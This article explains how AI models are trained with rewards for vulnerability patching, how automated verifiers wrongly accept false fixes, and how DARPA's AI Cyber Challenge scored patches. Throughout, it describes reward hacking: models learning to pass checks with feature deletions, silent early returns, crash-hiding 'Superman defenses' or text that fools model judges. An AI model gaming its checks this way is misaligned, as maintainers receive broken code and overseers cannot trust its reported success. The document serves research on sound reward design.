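# Rewarding AI models for defensive security work: patching, auditing and secure coding

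## Why a defence is harder to score than an attack

Defensive security work on software consists of finding flaws before attackers use them, repairing them, and writing new code without them. AI developers can train models for this work by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can usually confirm within seconds that an attack worked. Confirming that a repair worked is much harder, and a model rewarded for bad repairs learns to produce them.

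A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody do what the software should prevent, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a code change meant to remove the vulnerability. The field takes its labels from two public catalogues. A CVE is an entry for one publicly known vulnerability. A CWE is a type of weakness, such as path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates a file name to reach files outside the folder that a program shares.

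Many flaws in C and C++ programs are memory errors, in which the program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. These errors often have no visible effect, so testers add a sanitizer, which is instrumentation that stops the program and reports when it makes an illegal memory access or a similar error. Testers also rely heavily on fuzzing, which means running the program on a very large number of generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. An input that triggers a flaw is a proof of vulnerability, which many papers call a proof of concept (PoC).

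### How a score trains a model

A reward environment has a task, a sandbox for the model to work in and an automatic score. For patching, the task might be a code repository with one flaw, and the sandbox might be a container where the model can edit and compile the code. A program or model called the verifier checks each attempt and assigns the reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

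One common way to turn those ones and zeros into training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used for its reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

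If a model tries eight times to patch a flaw and two attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the two passing attempts more likely and the text of the other six less likely. When the score comes only at the end, every token (word fragment) in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the line that repaired the flaw gets no more credit than an unhelpful step earlier in the same attempt.

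Suppose that one of the two passes was a false fix, a patch that passes the verifier but leaves the flaw in place or breaks intended behaviour. It also gets +1.73, because the formula uses only the scores. A perfect verifier would have scored that attempt 0, giving it an advantage of about −0.38, and the one genuine fix would have received +2.65. The error therefore trains the model towards the bad patch instead of away from it, and weakens the training towards the good one. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. DeepSeek gave reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose, as a reason for scoring its reasoning tasks with fixed rules instead of a neural network.

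The model learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) deals with this by sampling more attempts and discarding the tasks on which all of them pass or all fail, which takes extra computing time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts until a group holds at least one pass and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the chance that an attempt passes. This is 3 attempts at p = 0.5, about 20 at p = 0.05, and about 100 at p = 0.01. Tightening a verifier to keep out false fixes also lowers p, so a strict verifier may give a weak model almost nothing to learn from.

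### One success against every possible attack

An attacker claims that some input breaks the program, and one such input is enough to prove it. In capture-the-flag exercises, for instance, the organisers hide a secret string in the target system, and a contestant who produces it has evidently got in. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, call such success "self-certifying".

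A defender claims that no input triggers the flaw and that every legitimate input still works. Tests can refute this claim, but passing them doesn't establish it, since almost any real program accepts far more inputs than anyone could run. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues illustrate the difference between attack and defence with a file server that has a path-traversal flaw. The attacker needs only one piece of request-handling code that builds a file path from user input, while the defender has to find and repair every such piece and can't simply switch off downloads, which are the server's purpose.

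The survey *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) lists three conditions for a valid security patch: it fixes the vulnerability, it introduces no new bugs or vulnerabilities, and it preserves the program's original functionality. These conditions can conflict. The easiest way to make code safe is to disable it, but that fails the third condition.

Scoring attacks has its own problems. A crash shows that a flaw exists, but not that an attacker could use it to take over the machine, and researchers have also found errors in the grading of proofs of vulnerability. Engineers can mostly fix these problems with a better test bench, but the problem of scoring a defence remains because no test bench can run every input.

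### The available checks

Designers of defensive environments therefore combine partial checks. The list below goes roughly from weak checks that need few resources to strong ones that need many, though a model judge needs fewer than its position suggests.

A build shows that the patched code still compiles, which an empty function also does.

Replay means running the original proof of vulnerability against the patched program. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, run each proof ten times because some flaws appear only on some runs. Replay still tests only one known input, or a handful, so it can miss faults in a patch, as a case from *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. In mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language, the compiler should pack a call's arguments into an array once there are 15 of them. Because of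 a wrong constant (14 instead of 13), it sometimes didn't, and the virtual machine that runs the compiled code then read an ordinary value as the address of an array and crashed. An AI agent added a type check at the point of the crash, which stopped the recorded crash but left the compiler producing bad code. A similar assignment elsewhere still read out of bounds, and some inputs now gave wrong answers without crashing.

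Regression tests are a project's existing tests, which check that old behaviour still works after a change. They catch a patch that breaks something the maintainers had thought to test, which may not include the code around the flaw. A developer's test is a better check, since the maintainers added it with their own fix to show how the repaired code should behave. Le and colleagues give an example from PHP, where the call `range(9.9, [])` crashed the interpreter. The maintainers corrected the type check. A more defensive patch raises an error whenever either argument is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the defensive one rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP allows by converting the string to a number. Only the developer's test catches this error. However, many fixes come without such a test, and one that encodes a project's conventions can fail a safe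 patch.

Further fuzzing looks for variants of the attack, and where the search starts affects how many it finds. In ten minutes per flaw, Shen and colleagues got a median of 33 new crashing variants from a fuzzer that began with the known attack and stayed near its path, against 4 from a conventional one. Ten minutes is a long time in training. DeepSeek trained one model for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, and fuzzing every attempt for ten minutes in a run of that size would take about a century of machine time. Fuzzing also depends on a visible failure. A sanitizer reports memory errors, but it does not detect when a program shows one customer another customer's invoices.

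Comparison with a reference fix can catch silent errors. The verifier runs the model's patched program and a trusted patched program on the same inputs and compares the results. Shen and colleagues point out that comparing internal variables may reject good patches, because two programs can behave identically and still pass through different intermediate states, so they compare final outputs. The method requires a correct fix to exist already. The survey that lists the three conditions also reports that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to fix the flaw fully and 5% introducing a new one.

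*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) found that developers of vulnerability-repair models often lacked a reliable check that runs the code, and that some instead rewarded textual similarity to the reference patch. Measuring similarity takes little compute and gives partial credit, so fewer groups end in all zeros. But *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) points out that similarity doesn't show that the vulnerability is gone. For example, a patch can match the reference almost word for word but still fail because a comparison in the code is reversed.

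Static analysis examines code without running it. Some systems scan the patched program again with the tool that found the flaw, and others use a solver to check that the code meets a logical constraint. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) attributes the weakness of static analysis to limited rule sets and path explosion. Path explosion is the rapid growth in the number of routes through a program, which forces the analyser to stop at a limited depth.

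A model judge is a language model that reads a patch and decides whether to accept it, and it can detect a disabled feature that no test covers. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), judges agreed with the results of running the code about 80% of the time, and they sometimes rejected correct patches that looked different from the reference. The judge in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed tests reproducing the bug. Many of its reasons were plausible, such as a root cause left in place, but for five patches it cited compilation errors in code that had evidently compiled. Training adds another risk, because the model can learn what the judge tends to approve. Gupta and Joshi report that attackers have got judges to approve an answer containing only a colon.

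Formal proof is the strongest check because a proof checker confirms that the code satisfies a mathematical statement for every input. Formal proofs and language rules that forbid dangerous operations are two ways to make software secure by construction, meaning that a whole class of flaws cannot occur. However, a proof covers only the properties that someone included in the statement.

### Three patches for an eight-byte buffer

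In April 2025 Meta released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities that fuzzing had found in real projects. The models it tested are long out of date, but the article that introduced it includes a small example that is still useful. A function reserves eight bytes of memory, copies its input there with C's `strcpy`, and prints the result. `strcpy` copies until the input ends, regardless of how much room there is. Text in C ends with a zero byte, so eight bytes hold seven characters, and anything longer overflows.

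Patch A below is Meta's own repair. B and C are the kind of thing a model might submit.

```c
/* A: a correct bound */
strncpy(buffer, input, sizeof(buffer) - 1);
buffer[sizeof(buffer) - 1] = '\0';

/* B: a silent early return */
if (strlen(input) >= sizeof(buffer)) return;
strcpy(buffer, input);

/* C: the copy and the printout deleted */
```

Suppose the project has an old test that inputs "cat" and checks that the program prints "cat". The maintainers, who chose patch A, added a test that inputs "elephants" and checks that the program prints the first seven letters.

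| Check | A: correct bound | B: early return | C: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | pass | pass | pass |
| Replay of the crashing input | pass | pass | pass |
| Regression test ("cat") | pass | pass | fail |
| Developer's test ("elephants") | pass | fail | fail |
| Further fuzzing for crashes | pass | pass | pass |
| Printed output compared with the reference fix | pass | fail on long inputs | fail |
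| Static analysis | pass | pass, unless the rule bans `strcpy` outright | pass |
| Model judge | probably pass | uncertain | probably fail |
| Proof of memory safety | pass | pass | pass |
| Proof of the full intended behaviour | pass | fail | fail |

Deleting the feature passes every check that looks only for memory errors, including a mathematical proof. Patch B is the awkward case. It is entirely secure, and Meta mentions a length check before copying as a legitimate repair. Whether B counts as a false fix depends on whether the maintainers want long inputs shortened or dropped, and that information reaches a verifier only if somebody puts it there, in a test, a reference fix or a specification. With build and replay as the reward, GRPO would push a model equally towards A, B and C. (A patch that refused only the one recorded input would also get through, and through the "cat" test as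 well; fuzzing would catch it.)

AutoPatchBench applies four of these checks: build, replay, ten minutes of fuzzing, and a comparison with the reference fix. The comparison inspects variables in the function that called the patched code. It would probably find no difference between the three patches in this toy example, since the patched function only prints and returns nothing to its caller. On real code, Meta's simple patch generator, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, produced patches that passed build and replay for 61.1% of the 113 flaws in an easier subset, but patches that also passed fuzzing and the comparison for only 5.3%.

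Meta then had security experts examine 44 patches that its model Llama 4 Maverick had written and that had passed the fuzzing. The experts accepted five. The automatic comparison accepted those five plus seven that the experts had rejected.

Meta suggested using the benchmark's tools as a reward for reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi's rating for verifiers, J, helps estimate how well that would work. J is 1 minus the share of wrong answers a verifier accepts minus the share of right answers it rejects. The comparison accepted 7 of 39 bad patches and rejected none of the good ones, so its J is about 0.82. If its errors fell at random, the comparison would be a decent training signal, and learning would only be somewhat slower. Even then, good patches were so rare that seven of its twelve rewards would have gone to false fixes.

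A patch verifier's errors are unlikely to be random. An early return that gets past a weak check once will tend to get past it again, so a model can learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger word "python". The model trained with that checker ended up getting 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% when trained with a clean checker.

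The developers might not notice that the verifier is accepting false fixes. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that the record of a training run, however complete, cannot reveal whether accepted answers are wrong if the verifier is its only source of information about correctness. Suppose two runs use the same model and verifier, but every accepted patch is sound in one run and some are false fixes in the other. The scores are identical, so the updates and logs are too, and a monitor that reads the logs cannot tell the runs apart. An audit can help by providing true verdicts on some of the accepted answers from outside the verifier. Moya and colleagues used such verdicts to correct the training of a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell, and its correctness recovered.

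Accurate judgements of whether a patch is correct mostly come from people. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) consider expert review usually reliable, but too much work given the number of vulnerabilities now waiting for a fix.

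## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: how it scored patches and what happened

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers tested patches against the attacks that all the contestants had found. This was a compromise between replaying one known attack, which is quick but easy to satisfy, and expert review, which is reliable but slow. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016) had a similar aim but used simplified programs on a contrived computer architecture, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025) by Team Atlanta, which won AIxCC.

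The most detailed study of the contest is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) had access to the organisers' database and the code of all seven finalists. Many of them belonged to Team Atlanta, one of the finalists, and several others worked for Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest.

### The 2025 final

Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, in which their systems worked unattended for about 143 hours. The organisers made 48 scored challenges from the code of 24 real projects, including the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox. They planted 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that they were unlikely to be in a language model's training data. Eight challenges had no planted flaw and were used only to search for real ones.

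In 16 challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole codebase. In the other 32, it received a code change and had six hours to find the flaws the change had introduced or exposed. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models, and no team used up either budget. The systems had no internet access beyond approved language models and whatever they needed to build the code.

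A flaw counted only if some input could crash the program through a harness, a small program that passes input to the code under test. This let the organisers check every proof of vulnerability automatically. The planted flaws still covered 34 types of weakness, including path traversal and command injection, because Java sanitizers can report such errors as crashes.

### The scoring formula

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) defines the score for each challenge as follows, and a team's total is the sum over all challenges:

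challenge score = accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + report assessments + bundles)

A proof of vulnerability is worth 2 points, a patch 6, and a correct judgement of a bug report 1. Each value shrinks steadily to half by the deadline:

time multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

When DARPA (2025) announced the rules in March, it stressed that a patch counted three times as much as a proof. According to Zhang and colleagues, the weights reflect how much developer time each submission saves, since a patch solves a problem that a proof only shows to exist. The organisers also sent out 13 bug reports that imitated the output of a static analyser. Five described flaws that did not exist, and each system had to say which reports were true.

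In a bundle, a team claims that at least two of a proof, a patch and one of the organisers' bug reports concern the same flaw. Correctly bundling a proof with a patch adds half their combined value to the score. Correctly linking a bug report adds 1 point if the bundle has only a proof, 2 if it has only a patch, and 3 if it has both. A perfect bundle submitted at the start of a challenge is therefore worth 7 points.

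One wrong pairing makes a bundle's value negative. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to +7, but DARPA's formula drops the bonus for the report when any pairing is wrong, so the largest possible loss seems to be 4 points. One finalist, Fuzzing Brain, lost a net 1.1 points on its Java bundles.

The accuracy multiplier depends on r, the share of a system's counted submissions in a challenge that were accurate:

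accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

DARPA wanted the penalty to discourage teams from submitting guesses in bulk. The fourth power makes it tiny for a fairly accurate system and large for a very inaccurate one.

### How DARPA tested a patch

The organisers first applied the patch, built the program and ran its functional tests. These could include the project's own public tests and tests written by the organisers, who did not always give systems a way to run them.

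After the deadline, the organisers collected the proofs from all seven teams, added their own, and grouped those that triggered the same flaw. A patch counted as repairing a flaw only if it stopped every crash in that flaw's group. In DARPA's example, teams A and D each have one proof of a flaw, team B has two, and the challenge's authors have one. A patch from team C has to stop all five crashes, even if team C never found a way to trigger the flaw.

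In *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), Trail of Bits, a New York security company that came second, expected this to favour systems that repair the root cause over those that filter out one crashing input. A team could also hurt its rivals, because a new proof that got past another team's patch would lower that team's accuracy, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025). Submitting extra proofs of the same flaw did not reduce a team's own accuracy, but only the latest one scored, and it was worth fewer points because it came later.

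The method was less reliable when only one team found a flaw, because the patches for it then faced few attacks. It also depended on the organisers grouping flaws correctly. If they wrongly merged two flaws, a correct patch for one of them would fail. If they split one flaw in two, a partial patch could earn full credit for half of it. The organisers could check the grouping of planted flaws against their own fixes, but they had no such fixes for previously unknown flaws.

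In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only with its own proof that the vulnerability existed. Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers dropped this rule for the final because it held back systems that were good at fixing vulnerabilities but weak at finding them.

DARPA then selected which of a system's patches would score. It preferred patches specific to one flaw, then the smallest set that repaired the most flaws, and then the latest submission. The selected patches counted as accurate. Working patches outside that set counted as inaccurate, as did patches that failed to build or failed to stop the crashes. A patch that built but failed the functional tests counted as neither, because, DARPA reasoned, developers routinely submit a patch, see a test fail and revise it.

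### A worked example

Suppose a system finds one flaw and submits a proof and a patch halfway through the challenge. The time multiplier is 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75. The proof earns 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points and the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Correctly bundling the two adds half their sum, or 3 points, for a total of 9 before the accuracy multiplier.

| Accurate share of submissions | Multiplier | Score |
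|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 9.00 |
| 90% | 0.9999 | 9.00 |
| 50% | 0.9375 | 8.44 |
| 25% | 0.6836 | 6.15 |

Being wrong half the time costs about 6%. For comparison, submitting everything halfway through instead of at the start costs 25%.

Now suppose the patch is a false fix and another team's proof exposes it. The patch earns nothing and the bundle loses 0.75 points. Two of the three submissions are inaccurate, so the multiplier is 0.80 and the score falls from 9 to 0.6. If no proof exposes the false fix and no test fails, the system keeps all 9 points. The score therefore depends far more on whether the organisers have a proof or test that catches the false fix than on the accuracy multiplier.

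### What a model would learn from this score

DARPA used the score to rank finished systems. The teams built these systems mainly on commercial language models, although Team Atlanta also trained a small model to retrieve relevant code. Using the score directly as a reward would train a model to guess.

The system with 9 points and three accurate submissions could also submit a patch for a suspected second flaw without a proof. A wrong patch would reduce r to 3/4 and lower the score by 0.035 points, while a correct one would add 4.5. Submitting the patch therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above 0.8%. The required chance rises with each wrong guess, but after three wrong guesses it is still only about 8% for the fourth. If the multiplier were r itself, the first guess would need a one-in-three chance.

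GRPO, which compares attempts within a group, would still give accuracy some weight. When all the attempts in a group repair the same flaw equally quickly, their scores differ only because of accuracy, and GRPO magnifies that difference by dividing by the standard deviation. But an attempt that repairs two flaws halfway through the time allowed, with half of its submissions wrong, scores 16.9, while an attempt that repairs one flaw with no wrong submissions scores 9. Training would favour the first attempt, although a maintainer might well prefer the second.

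Treating failed functional tests as neutral is sensible in a contest that imitates software development, but in training it would let a model resubmit a bad patch with small changes until it passed the tests. The decay in points over time is less of a problem. Five more minutes of fuzzing in a six-hour challenge reduced a patch's 6 points by about 0.04, so a model would still have good reason to check its work.

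DARPA addressed the remaining loopholes by banning them. It prohibited what it called "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that hide a problem. Its example was a patch for a double free, an error in which a program releases the same memory twice. Deleting every instruction that releases memory stops the crash, but the program then never releases any memory. DARPA also banned patches that start a separate process to hide a crash from the sanitizer. It barred teams from comparing the challenge code with their own copy of it because this could have revealed the planted flaws immediately.

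Auditors can enforce such rules on seven teams, but a training run may involve millions of attempts, so its designer would have to turn each rule into an automatic check. Some rules would be hard to check this way. For example, a model that remembers a project's public source code could spot the planted lines without opening another copy.

A training run also has no rival teams to supply proofs. A developer could imitate rivals by pooling the proofs from all attempts at a task and testing every patch against the pool. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for future contests, where systems would attack their competitors' patches.

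### Who won, and why

| Team | Final score | Proofs | Patches | Reports | Bundles | Lost to inaccuracy | Accurate patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 0.4 | 31 of 37 (83.8%) |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 0.6 | 19 of 24 (79.2%) |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 16.3 | 20 of 63 (31.7%) |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 13.5 | 14 of 60 (23.3%) |
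| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 0.3 | 3 of 4 (75.0%) |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1 of 3 (33.3%) |

These figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the points in each category already include the accuracy penalty.

The penalty for inaccuracy dropped Theori from second place to third, behind Trail of Bits. Without it, Theori would have had about 227 points and Trail of Bits 220. The drop cost Theori $1.5 million, since the second prize was $3 million and the third $1.5 million. Theori lost only 7.2% of its points, although more than two thirds of its counted patches were inaccurate. Team Atlanta calculated a larger penalty of nearly 10% by applying the formula to all of Theori's submissions together. DARPA applied it to each challenge separately, and Theori's bad submissions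 were concentrated in a few challenges.

DARPA counted a redundant patch as inaccurate even if it worked, so the last column of the table does not measure how many patches were wrong. Zhang and colleagues think Theori and Fuzzing Brain probably generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Shellphish reached 100% by being selective. Its system tested patches against up to 20 proofs per flaw, fuzzed the patched program for five minutes and waited at least an hour before submitting. Shellphish also had only 11 counted patches, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the particular flaws it patched may have helped.

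Teams disagreed about patching without a proof. According to Team Atlanta, Theori produced three correct patches by static analysis alone. Atlanta's own system could also patch without a proof, but the team decided against it after testing the option on an internal benchmark. A proof is not always necessary. In the network tool shadowsocks, a large parsing function contained five overflows that followed the same pattern, and three systems fixed some that they had no proof for.

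Systems that relied on proofs had trouble judging the bug reports. A crash in the right place could confirm a true report, but failing to find one did not show that a report was false, so Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits never rejected a report. Atlanta endorsed two of the false ones. Systems that used a language model to judge reports could also reject them. Of the 13 reports, 42-b3yond-6ug judged 10 correctly and Shellphish judged 9.

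Bundling was much easier. The systems wrote most of their patches in response to a particular proof, so they already had the pairing, and 91 of 99 bundles were correct. Seven of the eight failures came from a bad patch and one from a mistaken pairing. In practice, the bundle score mostly added an extra half to the points for flaws that a system had already found and repaired. It accounted for about a third of Atlanta's total.

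Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to system stability, so the ranking is a weaker guide to repair methods than the gaps between teams suggest. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped making progress partway through, probably after a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main server ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a submission bug, although only Atlanta earned more points for proofs. Atlanta also failed on some Java challenges, but it scored in every phase.

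### How many flaws the systems found and fixed

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA had first announced 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. In the semifinal a year earlier, which used different challenges, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%. Patches in the final took 45 minutes on average and ranged from one line to more than 300. Trail of Bits (2025) submitted the longest.

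DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, shown at the award ceremony, counts any successful proof, patch, report assessment or bundle as a success and puts total spending at $359,000. That implies about 2,360 successes, more than five times the roughly 430 submissions that counted as accurate. DARPA presumably included duplicates, since Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw. Dividing the $359,000 by the 99 accurate patches gives about $3,600 per patch, including the cost of finding the flaws.

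The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues list 25 in ten projects, ten in C and 15 in Java, with patches for 12. The most likely reason for the difference is timing. DARPA published its number right after the final and noted in its slides that more information would follow once disclosure to the maintainers was complete. Zhang and colleagues worked later from the full database. The count also depends on which crashes the investigators treat as one flaw, and a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev gives a total of 27.

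Most of the real Java flaws made a program run out of memory or overflow its stack. An attacker could use such a flaw to bring down a service, but usually not to take control of it.

### Patches that passed every check and were wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested which planted flaws an ordinary repair agent could have fixed under good conditions, without having to run a whole contest system. They tried MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from Team Atlanta's system that searches the code and writes a patch, and an August 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. For each of the 63 flaws, both agents received the organisers' proofs, the sanitizer's report and the crash record. Each agent had three runs per flaw and could produce up to three patches per run.

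The automatic checks were a build, a replay of the proofs and the functional tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that had passed and found 20 of Claude Code's 53 wrong (37.7%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (45.6%). That leaves 33 and 31 patches, which matches the number of flaws that Zhang and colleagues say each agent could repair. If a developer had trained these agents with the same checks as the reward, about two fifths of the rewards would have gone to wrong patches. Both agents used models that are now well out of date. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but the checks would still miss the ones they make.

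Some patches treated the symptom instead of the cause. PDFBox had flaws that caused endless loops, and the agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. The loop then ends, but the faulty logic is still there, and a long, legitimate document might hit the limit.

Other fixes were incomplete. In the image library libexif, a memory-handling function left a pointer to memory that was no longer valid. The agents changed the code that called the function but not the function itself, so another caller could trigger the same error.

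A patch could also change what the program does. The image library libavif uses neighbouring pixels when it converts colours, and one patch handled those pixels wrongly. It stopped the crash but produced incorrect colours at the edges, and no functional test covered that case.

Sometimes the repair introduced a new bug. An extra `break` statement in a patch for shadowsocks made part of the encoding logic unreachable.

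The last group of errors came from a lack of domain knowledge. A network packet contains a field giving its length, which an attacker can falsify. In Wireshark, some patches confused this length with the one the program had already verified.

The contest's pool of proofs might have exposed some of the incomplete fixes, because another team could have triggered the same fault in a different way. But it would not have exposed the wrong colours, because they don't cause a crash.

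Zhang and colleagues contrast the agents' error rates with those of the more accurate contest systems, which they put at 16% to 21%. These figures are the inaccuracy rates for Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits under the contest's own scoring. That scoring weakens the comparison because it counts redundant patches that may have worked as inaccurate, and it can miss a patch that changes behaviour in a way no test covers. DARPA planned further reviews of the patches after the round, but its guide gives too little detail to show whether they matched the two experts' review.

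A count of individual flaws is better evidence that the contest systems improved on simple agents. Together, the two agents could repair 36 different flaws. The contest systems missed nine of those but repaired 16 others, which gives DARPA's total of 43. For several of those 16, the agents had produced patches that passed the checks but were wrong.

No team succeeded on seven of the Java flaws. Four of these were endless loops, and one was a search pattern that takes extremely long to run on certain inputs. Current repair systems depend heavily on the crash record to locate a fault, and a program that hangs without crashing gives them little information. Some planted flaws were much easier to fix, because they were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", as in a capture-the-flag exercise, and a system only had to delete them. Fixing those is weak evidence that a system can repair a maintainer's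 honest mistake.

### Lessons and the bug hunt afterwards

The organisers assumed they could not design the contest perfectly in advance, so they used the semifinal and three unscored rounds to find problems. They discovered the fault in the rule about proofs during the semifinal. Designers of training environments could also let capable systems search for loopholes before training begins.

Many of the failures that Zhang and colleagues describe had causes outside the language models. One flaw in systemd, a core component of most Linux systems, crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times by default, but contest systems that tried a proof only once discarded valid ones. Building Wireshark took about eight minutes and Atlanta allowed 30 minutes per flaw, so its repair agents ran out of time on a Wireshark flaw that one of them could repair under laboratory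 conditions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard fuzzing and a simple repair agent would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

Zhang and colleagues also regret that the contest's logs were designed for live monitoring and scoring. The logs often do not show whether a system lacked the ability to repair a flaw or broke down, so they recommend that future contests record intermediate results and enter baseline systems alongside the teams. They would also like ways to evaluate whether a patch preserves the program's meaning, and a separate track for models with openly available weights. For practical use, they advise building cheaper systems, since the finalists' budgets came to hundreds of dollars per challenge and many volunteer developers have only one machine.

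DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who applied their systems to real software. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and followed how they dealt with the projects' maintainers. By the time the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, the database engine SQLite and the data store Redis. Unlike the competition software, these projects had no planted flaws and no organisers' fixes to compare patches with, and a patch helped users only if a maintainer accepted it.

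## Models trained to repair known vulnerabilities

The AIxCC finalists mostly used commercial models without further training. Other researchers have trained models specifically for repair, usually on flaws that a maintainer has already fixed, so that the human fix can serve as a reference answer. Some reward a patch for resembling that fix, while others test the patch in a rebuilt copy of the vulnerable program, which takes far more work.

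Models can be trained by reinforcement learning or by imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own scored attempts. In imitation, it learns to reproduce recorded attempts, often by a stronger model, and developers use checks only to choose which recordings to keep. So far, the best checks have tended to be used with imitation. The two larger reinforcement-learning projects described below ran no code, while the developers of the big collections of runnable tasks have used them only for imitation.

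### Resemblance to the human fix

In *SeCuRepair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to rewrite vulnerable C and C++ functions. The model receives the function along with information such as the flaw's location and CWE type. They decided against running the repaired code because the large collections of past fixes often lack a working build and tests, and because running code is resource-intensive and breaks easily. They also decided against a model judge, citing evidence that even strong models often fail to distinguish a vulnerable function from its patched version.

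Training began with imitation. GPT-5-mini wrote a diagnosis, a repair plan and a patch for each flaw, and Yang and colleagues kept the examples whose patch resembled the human one. They then used GRPO with eight attempts per flaw, starting with fixes that changed one or two places in a function and working up to fixes that changed more than five. A patch that does not parse as code scores 0. Any other patch gets the average of four similarities to the human fix, each between 0 and 1:

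reward = (text + syntax tree + data flow + control flow) / 4

The text score is BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared runs of one to four tokens. The syntax-tree score is the share of the human fix's subtrees that also occur in the model's patch. The data-flow score is the equivalent share for dependencies between values. The control-flow score compares the orders in which the statements can run, using an approximation because an exact comparison would take too long.

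Yang and colleagues added the last three scores so that a patch could earn a high reward without copying the human wording. One of their examples comes from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, where a function used a pointer without first checking that it pointed to anything:

```c
/* human fix */
if (descr->fields == nullptr) {
  return errors::Internal("Unexpected numpy data type");
}

/* SeCuRepair's fix */
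if (!descr->fields) {
  return errors::Internal("Invalid numpy type descriptor");
}
```

The two fixes do the same thing, apart from the wording of the error message, but the BLEU score for these lines is only about 0.50 if each operator and the whole message count as one token each. If another attempt matched the human fix except for using `!=` instead of `==`, the function would reject every valid pointer and still crash on an empty one, but the attempt's BLEU score would be about 0.84. The other three scores would not correct the ranking, because reversing a comparison leaves the flow of data and the shape of the code unchanged.

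In a GRPO group of just these two attempts, the broken patch would get an advantage of +1 and the correct one −1. Comparing whole functions instead of three lines would bring both rewards closer to 1, but the advantages would stay the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

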